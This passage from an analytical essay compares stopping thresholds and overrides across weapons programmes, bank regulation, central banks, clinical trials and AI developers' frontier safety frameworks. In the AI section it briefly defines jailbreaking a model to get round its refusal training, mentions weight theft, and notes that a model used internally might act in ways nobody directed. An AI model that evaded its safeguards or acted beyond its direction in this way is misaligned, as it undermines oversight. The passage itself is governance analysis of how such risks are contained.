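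Fischbacher and colleagues conclude that some investors know they will be reluctant to sell at a loss, and use the automatic order to commit themselves beforehand. But the commitment was fairly loose. Participants could change a limit in any round or switch it off by entering an extreme value, and seven of the 22 whose results the researchers could compare never used one. If the computer sold an asset, participants could immediately buy it back at the same price, but they generally didn't. The automatic sale may have worked largely because doing nothing left the asset sold, whereas in the reminder group doing nothing meant keeping it.

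The currency traders could also move their automatic orders, and did. That doesn't contradict the Konstanz result, which compares people who had such orders with people who had none. Even if some people weaken their orders, a group can still sell more of its losing investments than it would by hand. But the traders' behavior shows that people restrained by an automatic rule can watch the limit approaching and change it before it takes effect, so it matters who may amend the rule and how much notice they must give.

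The automatic sales clearly changed participants' decisions in this experiment but did not clearly improve their results. The median participant with automatic sales finished with 2,584 points, compared with 2,562 for participants overall, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Participants with a stronger disposition effect earned less, and the researchers expect that a longer game would have widened the gap between the groups.

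People who set a stop condition also assume that their earlier decision deserves more respect than their later one, which isn't obvious. A trader who moves her limit might say she now knows better what she wants. Heimer and colleagues examined this in a study of 160 people. After the first bet, they asked participants for the most they would be willing to lose and to gain in total, including what they had just won or lost. The choices were the same as in the earlier game, but the question drew attention to the final outcome. Participants accepted possible gains nearly three times as large as possible losses, whether they had won or lost the first bet. The researchers take this as evidence that the original plan is the better guide to what people want. A sceptic could reply that similar answers are unsurprising because the question resembled the one used to elicit the plans.

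### Rules and decisions from outside

Rules that people set for themselves are harder to apply when they depend on judgment. A trader can see whether a price has reached a limit, but a manager who has launched a new product has to judge whether it is failing, and may misread the evidence. The two main studies of self-imposed rules disagree.

Simonson and Staw's *Deescalation Strategies* (1992) compared several ways of making people more responsive to evidence that a project was going badly. One of the three most effective was to set minimum targets in advance, with a change of policy if the project missed them. Another was to make a bad outcome less threatening to the decision maker, which X also tried to do when it gave Foghorn's team a bonus for ending the project. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records a failed attempt by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) to reproduce parts of the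 study. They used materials as close to the originals as they could, then a stronger version. They were testing the effects of holding people accountable, so their work neither confirms nor refutes the result on minimum targets, which remains a single finding.

*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) reports controlled experiments in which senior executives had to decide whether to continue with a failing new product. The executives showed a strong bias towards continuing. The researchers tested five remedies. Having executives commit to their own stopping rule at launch did not help much, and neither did giving them better information.

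The executives distorted the information they received so that the launch looked more successful than it was. A person who does this can believe she is following her rule, because she reads the evidence as showing that the product has not yet failed. Another reason, according to Boulding and colleagues, is that managers have trouble writing an accurate stopping rule for a complicated situation.

Executives who committed to an informed rule from an external source distorted the new information less and were less inclined to stay with the failing product. Handing the decision to a new manager also helped. None of the five remedies removed the bias completely. The external rule came from somebody else and also drew on better knowledge than the executives' own rules, so it is unclear why it worked. A company that gave its managers good data on past launches and let them write their own rules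 might get some of the same benefit.

There is some evidence from real organisations that changing the decision maker helps people stop. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), cited in McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), concluded that banks became less committed to failing courses of action when their top managers changed. But banks do not replace their managers at random. A board that appoints a new manager after heavy losses may already have decided to write off bad loans, and the new manager has good reason to blame those loans on a predecessor.

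McNamara and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kirby and Davis (1998) in which closer monitoring reduced escalation. McNamara and colleagues studied a bank that used measures of this kind for troubled borrowers, and they describe an unintended consequence called *intervention avoidance*. The bank intervened when a lender downgraded a borrower, so some lenders avoided intervention by not downgrading borrowers whose condition had worsened.

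The bank had given part of the later decision to somebody else, but the intervention depended on a rating that the lender still assigned. The lender also had the most to lose from the intervention. A stricter response can make this problem worse by giving the lender a stronger reason to leave the rating unchanged. An AI developer has a similar incentive not to declare that its model has crossed a threshold if it would then have to hold the model back. Someone outside the lending team could assign the rating instead, but they would often know less about the borrower and might still depend on the lender for information.

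### From experiments to organisations

Of the three changes, making the response automatic has the best support. Fischbacher and colleagues isolated the effect of an automatic sale by giving one group a plan that included it and another a plan with a reminder. Evidence from the non-binding limits in the coin-toss game also supports this. The research on moving the decision to someone else studied people more like the managers who run projects, but the effects were partial and the findings on banks could have other explanations. Writing down one's own rule has the weakest support. Minimum targets helped in Simonson and Staw's study, but executives, currency traders and people betting on coin tosses mostly got round the rules they had set.

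The case for automatic responses still rests on a small experiment, with about 24 people in each group playing for an average of 17 euros. The brokerage data suggest that real stakes don't make people behave more sensibly, since those traders were using their own money and departed from their plans in the same direction as the people in the coin-toss game. But the traders were acting alone. In an organisation, the person who wants to continue has colleagues who can object, but also colleagues whose jobs depend on the project.

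The greater difficulty is that organisations rarely have an equivalent of the automatic sale. Software can close a currency position because the price is unambiguous and selling takes an instant. Ending a research programme requires people to decide that the evidence meets the condition, then reassign the staff and cancel the contracts. The nearest equivalent may be a budget that runs out on a fixed date unless someone outside the team approves more money, so that the people who want to continue have to make their case. None of these studies tested such an arrangement, and a team could still present its results too favourably when it asked for the money.

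The experiments also provide little evidence about false stops. In the executives' task the product was failing, and in the coin-toss game stopping cost nothing on average. Real projects sometimes recover after missing a milestone, and an automatic rule would end those along with the hopeless ones. At Konstanz, a participant who disagreed with the computer could buy the asset back in the same round at the same price. A company that disbands a research team may need years to rebuild it, so it has more reason to have someone review the halt before it takes effect. However, that review also gives the project's supporters another chance to keep it going.

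## What happens when institutions can override their own thresholds?

An organisation that lets someone review a halt before it takes effect has to trust that person to use the power well. Public arrangements for weapons costs, failing banks, interest rates and clinical trials show how this has worked. They differ in who may override the threshold and how hard it is to do so.

### Weapons costs

Congress passed the Nunn-McCurdy Act in 1982, after large cost overruns on the Black Hawk helicopter, the Patriot missile and other weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, the law's sponsors wanted only to require that overruns be reported, and hoped that bad publicity would make officials ask whether a weapon was still worth its new price.

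The indicator is the cost per unit. The Pentagon divides a programme's total spending on development, procurement and construction by the number of units it plans to buy, and does a second calculation for procurement alone. If either figure rises too far above an earlier estimate, the programme has a breach.

| Rise in unit cost above | Significant breach | Critical breach |
|---|---|---|
| The current estimate | 15% | 25% |
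| The original estimate | 30% | 50% |

Congress added the threshold measured against the original estimate in a defence act for the 2006 fiscal year. Until then, the Pentagon could avoid a breach by adopting a higher estimate as the new baseline. The change had an immediate effect. *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, counts 17 breaches in the reports for 2005, 13 of them against the original estimate.

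A significant breach requires only a report to Congress. After a critical breach, the Secretary of Defense must terminate the programme unless he certifies five things to Congress within 60 days of the breach report's due date. Under *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, he must certify that the programme is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would provide acceptable capability, that the new cost estimates are reasonable, that the programme has a higher priority than those that will lose money to pay for it, and that its management can control costs. Congress added this presumption of termination in 2009 out of concern that programmes with chronic overruns were surviving.

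The Secretary of Defense can override the threshold by certifying the programme, and the Secretary runs the department that wants the weapon. A separate official has to judge whether the cost estimates are reasonable, but he also works in the Pentagon. A Secretary who certifies a programme must still restructure it to deal with the causes of the overrun and withdraw its latest milestone approval, the formal permission to enter a phase of development or production. The programme generally can't sign new contracts until it earns a new approval.

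There were 24 critical breaches between 2007 and 2015, and the Congressional Research Service names three programmes that ended after one of them: an armed reconnaissance helicopter, the VH-71 presidential helicopter and a radio for ground vehicles. A fourth programme, a naval missile defence system, had ended in 2001. It isn't always clear that the breach was the reason, and GAO lists the VH-71 among five programmes that the Pentagon terminated at some point after a breach, possibly for other reasons. POGO's *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, a fact sheet from an advocacy group, calls certification a "simple box-checking exercise".

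The timing of the breaches favours continuing. More than half of those from 2007 to 2015 came after production had begun, when the Pentagon had already paid for most of the development. By then it makes sense to weigh the weapon against only the money still to be spent on it, and a programme that was a poor investment at the start can look worthwhile on that basis. The process is also slow, and can take up to 255 days, or 285 in some quarters of the year, from when a manager first has good reason to suspect a critical breach to the certification.

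The indicator can also mislead in both directions. The Pentagon cut its order for one type of small bomb from 24,000 to 12,600 because it needed fewer. The price of each bomb fell slightly, but the fixed costs were spread over about half as many bombs, so the official unit cost rose by 17% and the programme had a significant breach. In the other direction, the manager of the Marine Corps' AH-1Z helicopter programme reportedly said it had reduced a planned purchase from 105 to 58 "to avoid a critical Nunn-McCurdy breach". McNamara and colleagues found this kind of avoidance among bank lenders.

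Nunn-McCurdy breaches have become rarer. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) gives an average of 2.4 a year over the ten years from 2012, down from about 5.7 over the 13 years from 1997. The law may have made managers more careful, but few analysts credit it, and tighter budgets, better estimates and fewer new programmes could also explain the fall.

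One certification has turned out badly. In 2010 Raytheon won the contract for OCX, a new ground control system for GPS satellites. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that OCX was due in 2016 and had a Nunn-McCurdy breach that year. To continue the program, the Secretary had to certify that no cheaper alternative would do. A Chinese defence university, NUDT (2026), dates the recertification to October 2016. Work continued for about another decade, but OCX never went into service. The Pentagon terminated it in April 2026 after spending about $6.27 billion, according to Inside GNSS's *Space Force Terminates GPS Next Generation Ground Control Program After $6.27 Billion*. Breaking Defense's *Space Force kills OCX GPS ground control system, citing ‘insurmountable’ challenges* (2026) adds that the existing control system will stay in use. The certification may still have been true in 2016, because the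 existing system could have been inadequate then and improved since.

### The Sentinel missile

The largest recent case is the Sentinel, a nuclear missile that Northrop Grumman is developing to replace the Minuteman III. Military Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026) gives its original cost as about $77.7 billion. By January 2024 the projected cost had risen to about $160 billion, and the Pentagon declared a critical breach. In July the Pentagon decided the missile was too important to national security to cancel. It withdrew the development approval it had granted in 2020, ordered the Air Force to restructure the programme, and estimated the cost after restructuring at $140.9 billion, 81% above the original figure.

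Most of the overrun came from the silos and launch centres. The Air Force had planned to reuse much of the Minuteman infrastructure, but found that a lot of it was too old or too expensive to upgrade. In spring 2025 it decided to build new silos instead. It now plans 450 and may put just over a quarter of them on land it doesn't yet own (Hadley, 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*). An official notice of October 2026 says the original approach "could not be carried forward" (summarised in The Vanguard USA, *Sentinel ICBM review reopens as Air Force turns to new silos*). The Air Force expects to finish the new environmental review in spring 2028.

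The breach therefore led to a major change of plan but not a halt. Technical work continued throughout the restructuring, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* (2026). By September 2026 engineers had stacked a complete inert missile (Stassis, 2026: *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*). In early December, Interfax's *ВВС США утвердило намеченное на 2027 год первое летное испытание МБР Sentinel* relayed Northrop Grumman's announcement that the Air Force had approved flight tests for 2027. The Air Force was aiming for a new milestone approval by the end of 2026 and initial operational capability in the early 2030s rather than 2029.

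The new cost estimate took longer. General Dale White, who oversees the programme, told senators that it would be complete in summer 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Sentinel Cost Estimate To Be Provided This Summer*. In September, Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* (2026) reported that the figures were not ready. More than two years after the override, the main public figure was still roughly that of July 2024, which predates the decision to dig new silos.

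The Pentagon may have been right not to cancel the Sentinel missile. Without a replacement, the Air Force would have to rely on the Minuteman III, which is over 50 years old. Even with the Sentinel, delays may keep the Minuteman in service until 2050, 14 years longer than planned, according to a GAO assessment covered in Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (2026). But if officials regard a weapon as indispensable, no overrun will make them cancel it, and the threshold can only force them to reconsider how they build it.

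### Failing banks

In the 1980s, American regulators often let insolvent savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover, and the losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with *prompt corrective action*, a set of rules that leaves regulators much less choice.

The indicator is a bank's capital (its assets minus its debts) as a share of its assets. Regulators place each bank in one of five categories, from "well capitalized" to "critically undercapitalized", and the restrictions tighten as that share falls. An undercapitalised bank must limit its growth and submit a plan to rebuild its capital. Once a bank's tangible equity falls to 2% of its total assets, the regulator has 90 days to appoint someone to run it or wind it up.

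Regulators can override that last step only if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation agrees that something else would work better, and they have to renew the decision to get more time. The corporation has a good reason to be strict, because it repays insured depositors when a bank fails. The Secretary of Defense, by contrast, covers overruns largely from other programmes' budgets.

Narrowing the override did not prevent the losses. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office reviewed the system's performance in the financial crisis and found that every bank that went through the process because of weak capital and then failed had cost the insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those at failed banks that had never gone through the process. The main weakness was that the threshold measured capital, which usually deteriorates well after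 a bank's loans, earnings or management do. By the time a bank crosses the threshold, it may be beyond rescue. Regulators had the power to act sooner but didn't use it consistently.

Silicon Valley Bank failed without crossing the capital threshold, so nobody had to override it. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. At the end of 2022, it had about $15 billion in unrealised losses on bonds it intended to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its entire equity. Accounting rules kept those losses out of its capital ratio, so it still counted as well capitalised on 9 March 2023, when depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day. Regulators closed it the next morning.

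### Interest rates and unemployment

In December 2012 the Federal Reserve said it expected to keep its interest rate near zero at least as long as US unemployment stayed above 6.5%. This held only if the Fed forecast inflation of no more than 2.5% one to two years ahead and longer-term inflation expectations remained stable. In August 2013 the Bank of England similarly promised not to raise its rate from 0.5% before unemployment fell to 7%, unless forecast inflation, inflation expectations or a threat to financial stability required it to act sooner. These exceptions were escape clauses in the sense used earlier.

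Both central banks insisted that the figures were thresholds and not triggers. Once unemployment fell to the threshold, each bank could raise its interest rate but did not have to. Reaching the threshold therefore required only a review by the same committee that had made the promise.

Both committees changed the rule before unemployment reached the threshold. The Bank of England had expected unemployment to take about three years to fall from 7.8% to 7%. By January 2014 the published rate was already 7.1%, and the following month the Bank replaced the threshold with broader guidance about spare capacity in the economy. The Federal Reserve dropped its threshold in March, when unemployment was 6.7%, and said it would consider a wide range of information instead.

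With hindsight, these decisions look sound. Unemployment had fallen quickly, but wages and prices were still rising slowly, which suggested that the economy had further to recover than the unemployment rate implied. The Federal Reserve didn't raise its rate until December 2015, when unemployment was 5%, and the Bank of England waited until November 2017. If the thresholds had been automatic triggers, both would have raised rates in 2014, when inflation was already low. But the promise was meant to let families and businesses plan ahead, and they have less reason to rely on a central bank's next guidance if it rewrote the last within months.

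### Clinical trials

Two groups can override a clinical trial's stopping boundaries. The first is the independent data monitoring board, whose members are typically doctors and statisticians with no stake in the result. In a well-run trial, the board knows which treatment is ahead, while the investigators usually don't. It compares the accumulating data with the boundaries and recommends whether to continue, but it can treat the boundaries as guidance. The second is the sponsor or steering committee, which makes the final decision and can reject the board's advice.

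The Women's Health Initiative, a US study of hormone treatment after menopause, illustrates the roles of the monitoring board and the sponsor. In one trial, more than 16,000 women took either oestrogen with progestin or a placebo. In May 2002 the board recommended stopping because breast cancer had crossed its preset boundary for harm and the overall risks exceeded the benefits. The sponsor, the National Institutes of Health, stopped the treatment that July, after an average of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5. A second trial tested oestrogen alone. Its results had crossed no boundary and the board was divided, but the sponsor ended the treatment in early 2004, about a year ahead of schedule. It judged that a higher risk of stroke was unacceptable in healthy women when the treatment showed no benefit for the heart.

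A board can also use its discretion to continue. In the CHARM trials of candesartan, a drug for heart failure, an early difference in deaths met the guideline for stopping. The board continued the trials, and by the end the difference had shrunk and narrowly missed ordinary statistical significance. If the board had stopped at the boundary, doctors would have overestimated how many lives the drug saved.

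### When is an override worth having?

People who write a rule can't foresee everything. The Bank of England didn't know in August 2013 how fast unemployment would fall, and the Pentagon can breach a cost limit by wasting money or simply by buying fewer bombs. The argument against overrides is that the people who use them are often the people the rule was meant to restrain. They can nearly always find something the rule's writers didn't know, as the managers who approved the launch of the space shuttle Challenger did. The executives studied by Boulding and colleagues would presumably have distorted the evidence just as badly when deciding whether to override a rule.

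Both arguments fit into the cost rule from earlier, in which F is the cost of a false stop and M the cost of a missed stop. Let q be the share of cases in which a halt is really needed once the condition has been met. Let a be the chance that the decider overrides a needless halt, and b the chance that she overrides a needed one. Allowing overrides does more good than harm if:

(1 − q) × a × F > q × b × M

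New information makes a decider more likely to override needless halts, and bias makes them more likely to override needed ones. If half of the halts are needed and a missed stop does three times as much harm as a needless one, allowing overrides does more good than harm only when the decider is more than three times as likely to override a needless halt as a needed one.

The Pentagon terminated programmes after only three of the 24 critical breaches from 2007 to 2015, but this is weak evidence of bias because we don't know how many programmes should have ended. If only three should have, the Pentagon may have judged every case correctly. If the right number was 12, it wrongly continued in at least nine cases. That record would be no worse than cancelling after every breach only if a needless cancellation cost at least three-quarters as much as a needless continuation. What happened to the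 surviving programmes is better evidence, and the OCX programme counts against the Pentagon.

The case for an override is strongest when the indicator is unreliable and the decider has little to gain from continuing. This was roughly true of the central banks, which had no failing project to defend and could raise rates at a later meeting if they turned out to be wrong. The opposite was true of regulators in the 1980s. The indicator correctly showed that the savings institutions were insolvent, closing them would have been embarrassing, and waiting increased the losses.

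If an indicator is wrong in a predictable way, an institution can correct it without giving anyone more discretion. After cases like the small bomb, Congress wrote an exception for programmes whose unit cost rises mainly because the Pentagon changes how many units it buys. Such a programme keeps its milestone approval only if, without that change, its costs would have grown by no more than 5% over the current estimate or 10% over the original, and only if rising costs, delays or technical problems didn't cause the change. The Secretary must explain the decision to Congress in writing. This exception is much harder to abuse than a general finding that a weapon is essential.

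Letting the people in charge of a project stop it early is less risky than letting them continue past a threshold, because they are seldom too eager to end it. Bank regulators could have acted on bad loans long before capital fell, and the sponsor of the oestrogen trial stopped it before the results crossed any boundary. A rule can therefore leave people free to stop before the threshold while making it difficult to continue past it. However, ending a trial early leaves doctors with less evidence about the treatment's long-term effects.

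The trial boards have broad discretion but are better protected against bias than the other three arrangements. Board members know the results but gain nothing if the trial continues, while the investigators, who may badly want it to succeed, don't know the results. At the Pentagon, the department that wants the weapon has the information and makes the decision. POGO proposes requiring the Secretary to get explicit approval from Congress to continue a programme after a critical breach. That would move the decision outside the department, but many members of Congress would have their own reasons to keep the Sentinel going, since by Northrop Grumman's count it employs more than 10,000 people and has 500 suppliers across the country.

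## How do AI developers define the thresholds that should stop them?

AI developers have mostly written their own thresholds, which they also interpret and can amend, whereas Congress wrote the cost limits for weapons programmes and the capital rules for banks. Most of the developers' frameworks rest on if-then commitments, under which a model with a dangerous capability requires safeguards and the developer must delay if those safeguards are missing.

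### From a capability to a delay

In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky considers a model that could advise an amateur on making a weapon of mass destruction, and gives rough figures for the terms in the threshold. The amateur probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise. A "substantial chance" of success might mean more than 10%. Developers need figures like these to design a test, because a model that could help a trained chemist might be useless to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

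Since nobody can run the real experiment, Karnofsky suggests having a human expert stand in for a future model. One group of volunteers works on a harmless but similar task and can ask the expert for advice over Slack, while a second group works without the expert. Comparing the groups shows which steps amateurs fail at and where advice helps most. Developers can then turn the conversations into a quick test, for instance by giving the model a volunteer's photo of a project in progress and comparing its diagnosis with the expert's. The experiment would also test the assumption behind the threshold, because if amateurs fail even with an expert's help, a model with the same knowledge is less dangerous than it seems.

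A developer can build in a safety buffer by requiring safeguards as soon as such tests suggest that the capability is near. The safeguards have to stop users from "jailbreaking" the model, which means finding a way of talking to it that gets round its training to refuse. They also have to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights, because a thief can remove that training altogether. A developer might accept its safeguards against jailbreaks as sufficient only after a dedicated team has tried and failed to get dangerous help from the model. The research organisation RAND has published guidelines on the security needed to stop different kinds of attacker from stealing weights.

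In practice, a developer that can't protect the weights would probably have to pause development at the first warning signs, because otherwise it could finish training a model it isn't allowed to keep.

Karnofsky admits that the approach has serious limitations. The first policies were about a year old when he wrote, and he thought many of their tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived after another year or two. Nobody can rule out that a model has a dangerous capability, so the commitments may never satisfy people who think the risk is huge and imminent. The commitments also suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents, and developers may be preparing for the wrong catastrophes. He doubts that voluntary promises will stop companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities, and thinks developers should eventually face stricter rules than they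 would write for themselves.

A promise that only careful developers keep could also let careless ones take the lead. Karnofsky's partial remedy is an escape clause that lets a developer drop its commitments if a rival that isn't following them is close to building more capable models. This makes the promise easier to give, but the developer has to judge how close the rival is, usually without seeing the rival's work, and when it would like to drop its commitments.

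### OpenAI's two levels

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, covers risks of "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI defines two levels of capability in each of three areas. A *High* capability significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, while a *Critical* capability creates a meaningful risk of a threat with no ready precedent.

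| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full engineering or synthesis of a threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Develops, with no human involved, working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems, or plans and executes "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from only a high-level goal |
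| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months |

A zero-day exploit is a way of attacking a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. The first half of the Critical cyber threshold requires such exploits for "many" systems but doesn't define "many". The second half sets no number of targets, so a model might meet it sooner. A developer could reasonably conclude from the same test results that a model has met the threshold or that it hasn't.

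The speed condition for self-improvement is more exact, but it is a lagging indicator. OpenAI's example is a generation of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, taking only four weeks. If the "several months" this pace must last means three, OpenAI would go through about three generations before meeting the condition. The alternative condition, a superhuman research agent, is meant to give an earlier warning.

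OpenAI first runs automated tests, with scores set in advance, to decide whether a model has reached a level. It may follow these with slower studies, such as laboratory trials or assessments by outside experts. The scores are only one part of the company's "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

A model at the High level must have adequate security while OpenAI develops it, and safeguards against the relevant dangers before release. If a model reaches the Critical level in any of the three areas, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Even then, a separate rule requires the safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently during development.

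The halt therefore fills a gap in the framework. Version 2 gives examples of safeguards for High models only, and OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical. Waiting made some sense in April 2025, when it was hard to know which safeguards a Critical model would need. But it allows the company to write the condition for resuming work when it already has a model it wants to finish. The instruction is also unclear about whether OpenAI must stop work only on the model that crossed the threshold or on its successors too. The wording became important in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra.

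Even the High standard is hard to check, because the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the safeguards against misuse "fine directions" but objects that the company hasn't said how much assurance would be enough.

OpenAI also has an escape clause, narrower than Karnofsky's. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's, which is an easy condition to meet if the other developer has almost none. The condition on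 overall risk is more demanding in principle, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met, and a rival's reckless release raises the baseline from which OpenAI measures any increase.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. Company leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

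The advisory group also recommends amendments to the framework, and leadership decides whether to adopt them. OpenAI's chief executive is in a similar position to the Secretary of Defense after a cost breach, but has more freedom. The Secretary must certify five things to Congress and cannot rewrite the Nunn-McCurdy Act, while OpenAI's leadership can change the framework and doesn't need the board's approval before letting a model go ahead.

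### Google DeepMind and Meta

Under its 2024 framework, as Karnofsky quotes it for the Carnegie Endowment, Google DeepMind would put further deployment or development on hold, or take other steps to keep a model within the rules, if the model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready. Version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) instead lists the conditions under which a model poses an acceptable risk. Its section on accepting risk doesn't specify what happens to a model that fails to meet them.

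The main thresholds are *critical capability levels*. A model reaches the cyber level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional "expected harm at severe scale". This definition describes a harm more than an ability, so it is close to what Koessler and colleagues call a risk threshold. But it gives no figure for how likely or how large the harm must be, so people outside the company can't easily check whether a model has reached the level.

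The company sets an alert threshold below each critical level, meant to warn it in time to act if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses the danger and draws up a response plan. If it finds that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. Correcting a badly placed threshold makes sense, but this allows the company to change the threshold after a model has reached it.

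When a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google DeepMind must have adequate deployment safeguards before releasing it externally, but not before using it internally or developing it further. If a model reaches a critical level for speeding up or automating AI research, the safeguards must also be in place before high-risk internal use. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that a company is likely to build such a model into its own development process, where the model might act in ways nobody directed.

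For continued development, Google DeepMind's main requirement is adequate security for the model's weights. It may judge its security adequate if it matches that of other models with similar capabilities, and it doesn't have to announce that it has relied on this provision. OpenAI's escape clause would require it to stay more protective than a laxer rival and to acknowledge the change publicly. Google DeepMind argues that strict security does little good unless the whole field adopts it, since criminals could otherwise turn to a less protected model. That may be true, but if every developer reasons this way, none has to be the first to tighten security.

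Meta has changed both its threshold and its description of the response. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) surveys published frameworks and quotes Meta's first version. In that version, a model reached the critical threshold if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could end in catastrophe, and Meta would stop development if it could not reduce the risk. It would pause while it looked for other barriers to the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add new scenarios to the framework and assess the model again. Meta could therefore revise the threshold because a model had reached it. The revision might be correct, since a model that helps with one step of an attack may be harmless if another step is still too difficult. But it would depend on Meta finding, during a costly pause, that the danger was smaller than it had thought.

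Meta published a replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in April 2026. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new version as more rigorous, and in one respect it clearly is. To meet the threshold, a model now needs only to "substantially contribute" to a dangerous scenario, rather than be the only thing that makes it possible. Meta has also added loss of control to its list of catastrophic risks. The introduction says Meta would deploy or develop a model that meets the threshold "when safeguards are defined, implemented, and validated". Read strictly, this means development has to wait for the safeguards, though the wording is less blunt than the earlier promise to stop.

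The three companies' current frameworks compare as follows.

| Part | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Automated tests with preset scores, then deeper studies if needed | Early warning tests, expert assessments and other evidence | Automated and human tests, attempts to provoke misuse, and studies of how much the model helps people |
| Threshold | High and Critical | Critical capability levels, and lower "tracked" levels in some areas | Risk levels based on how much the model contributes to catastrophic scenarios |
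| Response | High: safeguards before release. Critical: halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Release only if the remaining risk is acceptable; continue development if security is adequate | Deploy or develop once safeguards are in place and validated |
| Decider | Chief executive or a delegate; the board may reverse the decision | The "appropriate governance function" | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |
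| Amendment | Advisory group recommends and leadership decides; yearly review | Yearly review; "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the new version | Yearly review; the Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for updates |

OpenAI gives the clearest instruction to halt. Meta names the people who decide, whereas Google DeepMind identifies them only by function. All three companies judge internally whether a model has reached a threshold, and can change the threshold afterwards.

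### When other developers would halt

The latest edition of METR's survey, from December 2025, covers twelve frameworks. It finds conditions for halting deployment in nine of them and for halting development in eight. Six have both, and only the framework of Cohere, a developer of models for businesses, has neither.

These counts include some loose commitments. METR lists NVIDIA among the eight because its framework mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", which leaves open what would make a pause necessary. It lists OpenAI among the nine partly because of a passage that lets leadership accept any remaining risk. Since the survey, Google DeepMind and Meta have published new versions of their frameworks, and Anthropic has withdrawn its commitment to pause.

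Microsoft has made one of the plainest commitments. If it identifies a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce, it will pause development and deployment until better safeguards exist. It looks for early signs of dangerous capabilities during training, after training and before deployment, and at least every six months. If it finds any, it assigns the model a risk level from low to critical, and its safeguards must then keep the risk at medium. The response is clear, but the risk levels are defined in words, such as "meaningful uplift" to an expert's ability to make a new weapon.

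G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, requires itself to restrict deployment if it can't prevent misuse of a model, and to pause work on further capabilities if it can't secure the model. Amazon promises not to deploy a model whose dangers it can't adequately reduce, but METR doesn't list Amazon among the companies with conditions for halting development. That could leave a gap, because thieves can steal an unreleased model.

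Two companies define their thresholds with numbers. One of them, Magic, which makes coding models, set its threshold at 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a public test of programming ability. If a model passed that mark before Magic had adequate tests for dangerous capabilities, the company would halt further development until the tests were ready. Anyone who knew the score could tell whether the model had passed the threshold. The score is weak evidence of danger, but Magic can avoid the halt fairly easily by preparing its tests in time.

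xAI's figures measure the model's behaviour after safeguards are in place. To deploy a model, it requires the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. These are closer to the key control indicators of Campos and colleagues than to capability thresholds. They are easy to check but not necessarily strict. A model that lied in 49% of cases would meet the honesty condition, and a user who can ask many questions might get some use out of a 4% answer rate.

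The more exact thresholds in these frameworks tend to measure something only indirectly related to the feared harm, while those that describe the harm itself depend on judgement. A company could combine the two by letting an exact score trigger a temporary halt and asking experts to decide whether to lift it. The people who want to continue would then bear the burden of proof, as under the rule "halt unless danger is ruled out".

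### What the law adds

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. According to the excerpts in METR's survey, the framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, and how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. When it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

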